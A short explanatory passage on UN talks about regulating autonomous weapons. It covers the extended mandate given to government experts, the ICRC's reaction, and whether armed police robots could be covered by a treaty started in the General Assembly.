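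The compromise gives a group of government experts two more years to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to these weapons, along with other possible measures. The ICRC (2026) regretted that it gave no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. A News reports that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. It might become a protocol like the convention's existing ones on mines and blinding lasers, or it might not be binding. The decision itself creates no new restrictions (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026).

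Even a binding protocol would probably leave out armed police robots, because the convention covers armed conflicts and ordinary policing isn't one. Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly as another place to start negotiations. No single country can block a vote there, and the Assembly isn't limited to the conduct of war, so a treaty started there could cover armed police robots as well as military ones. But the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva could refuse to join it.
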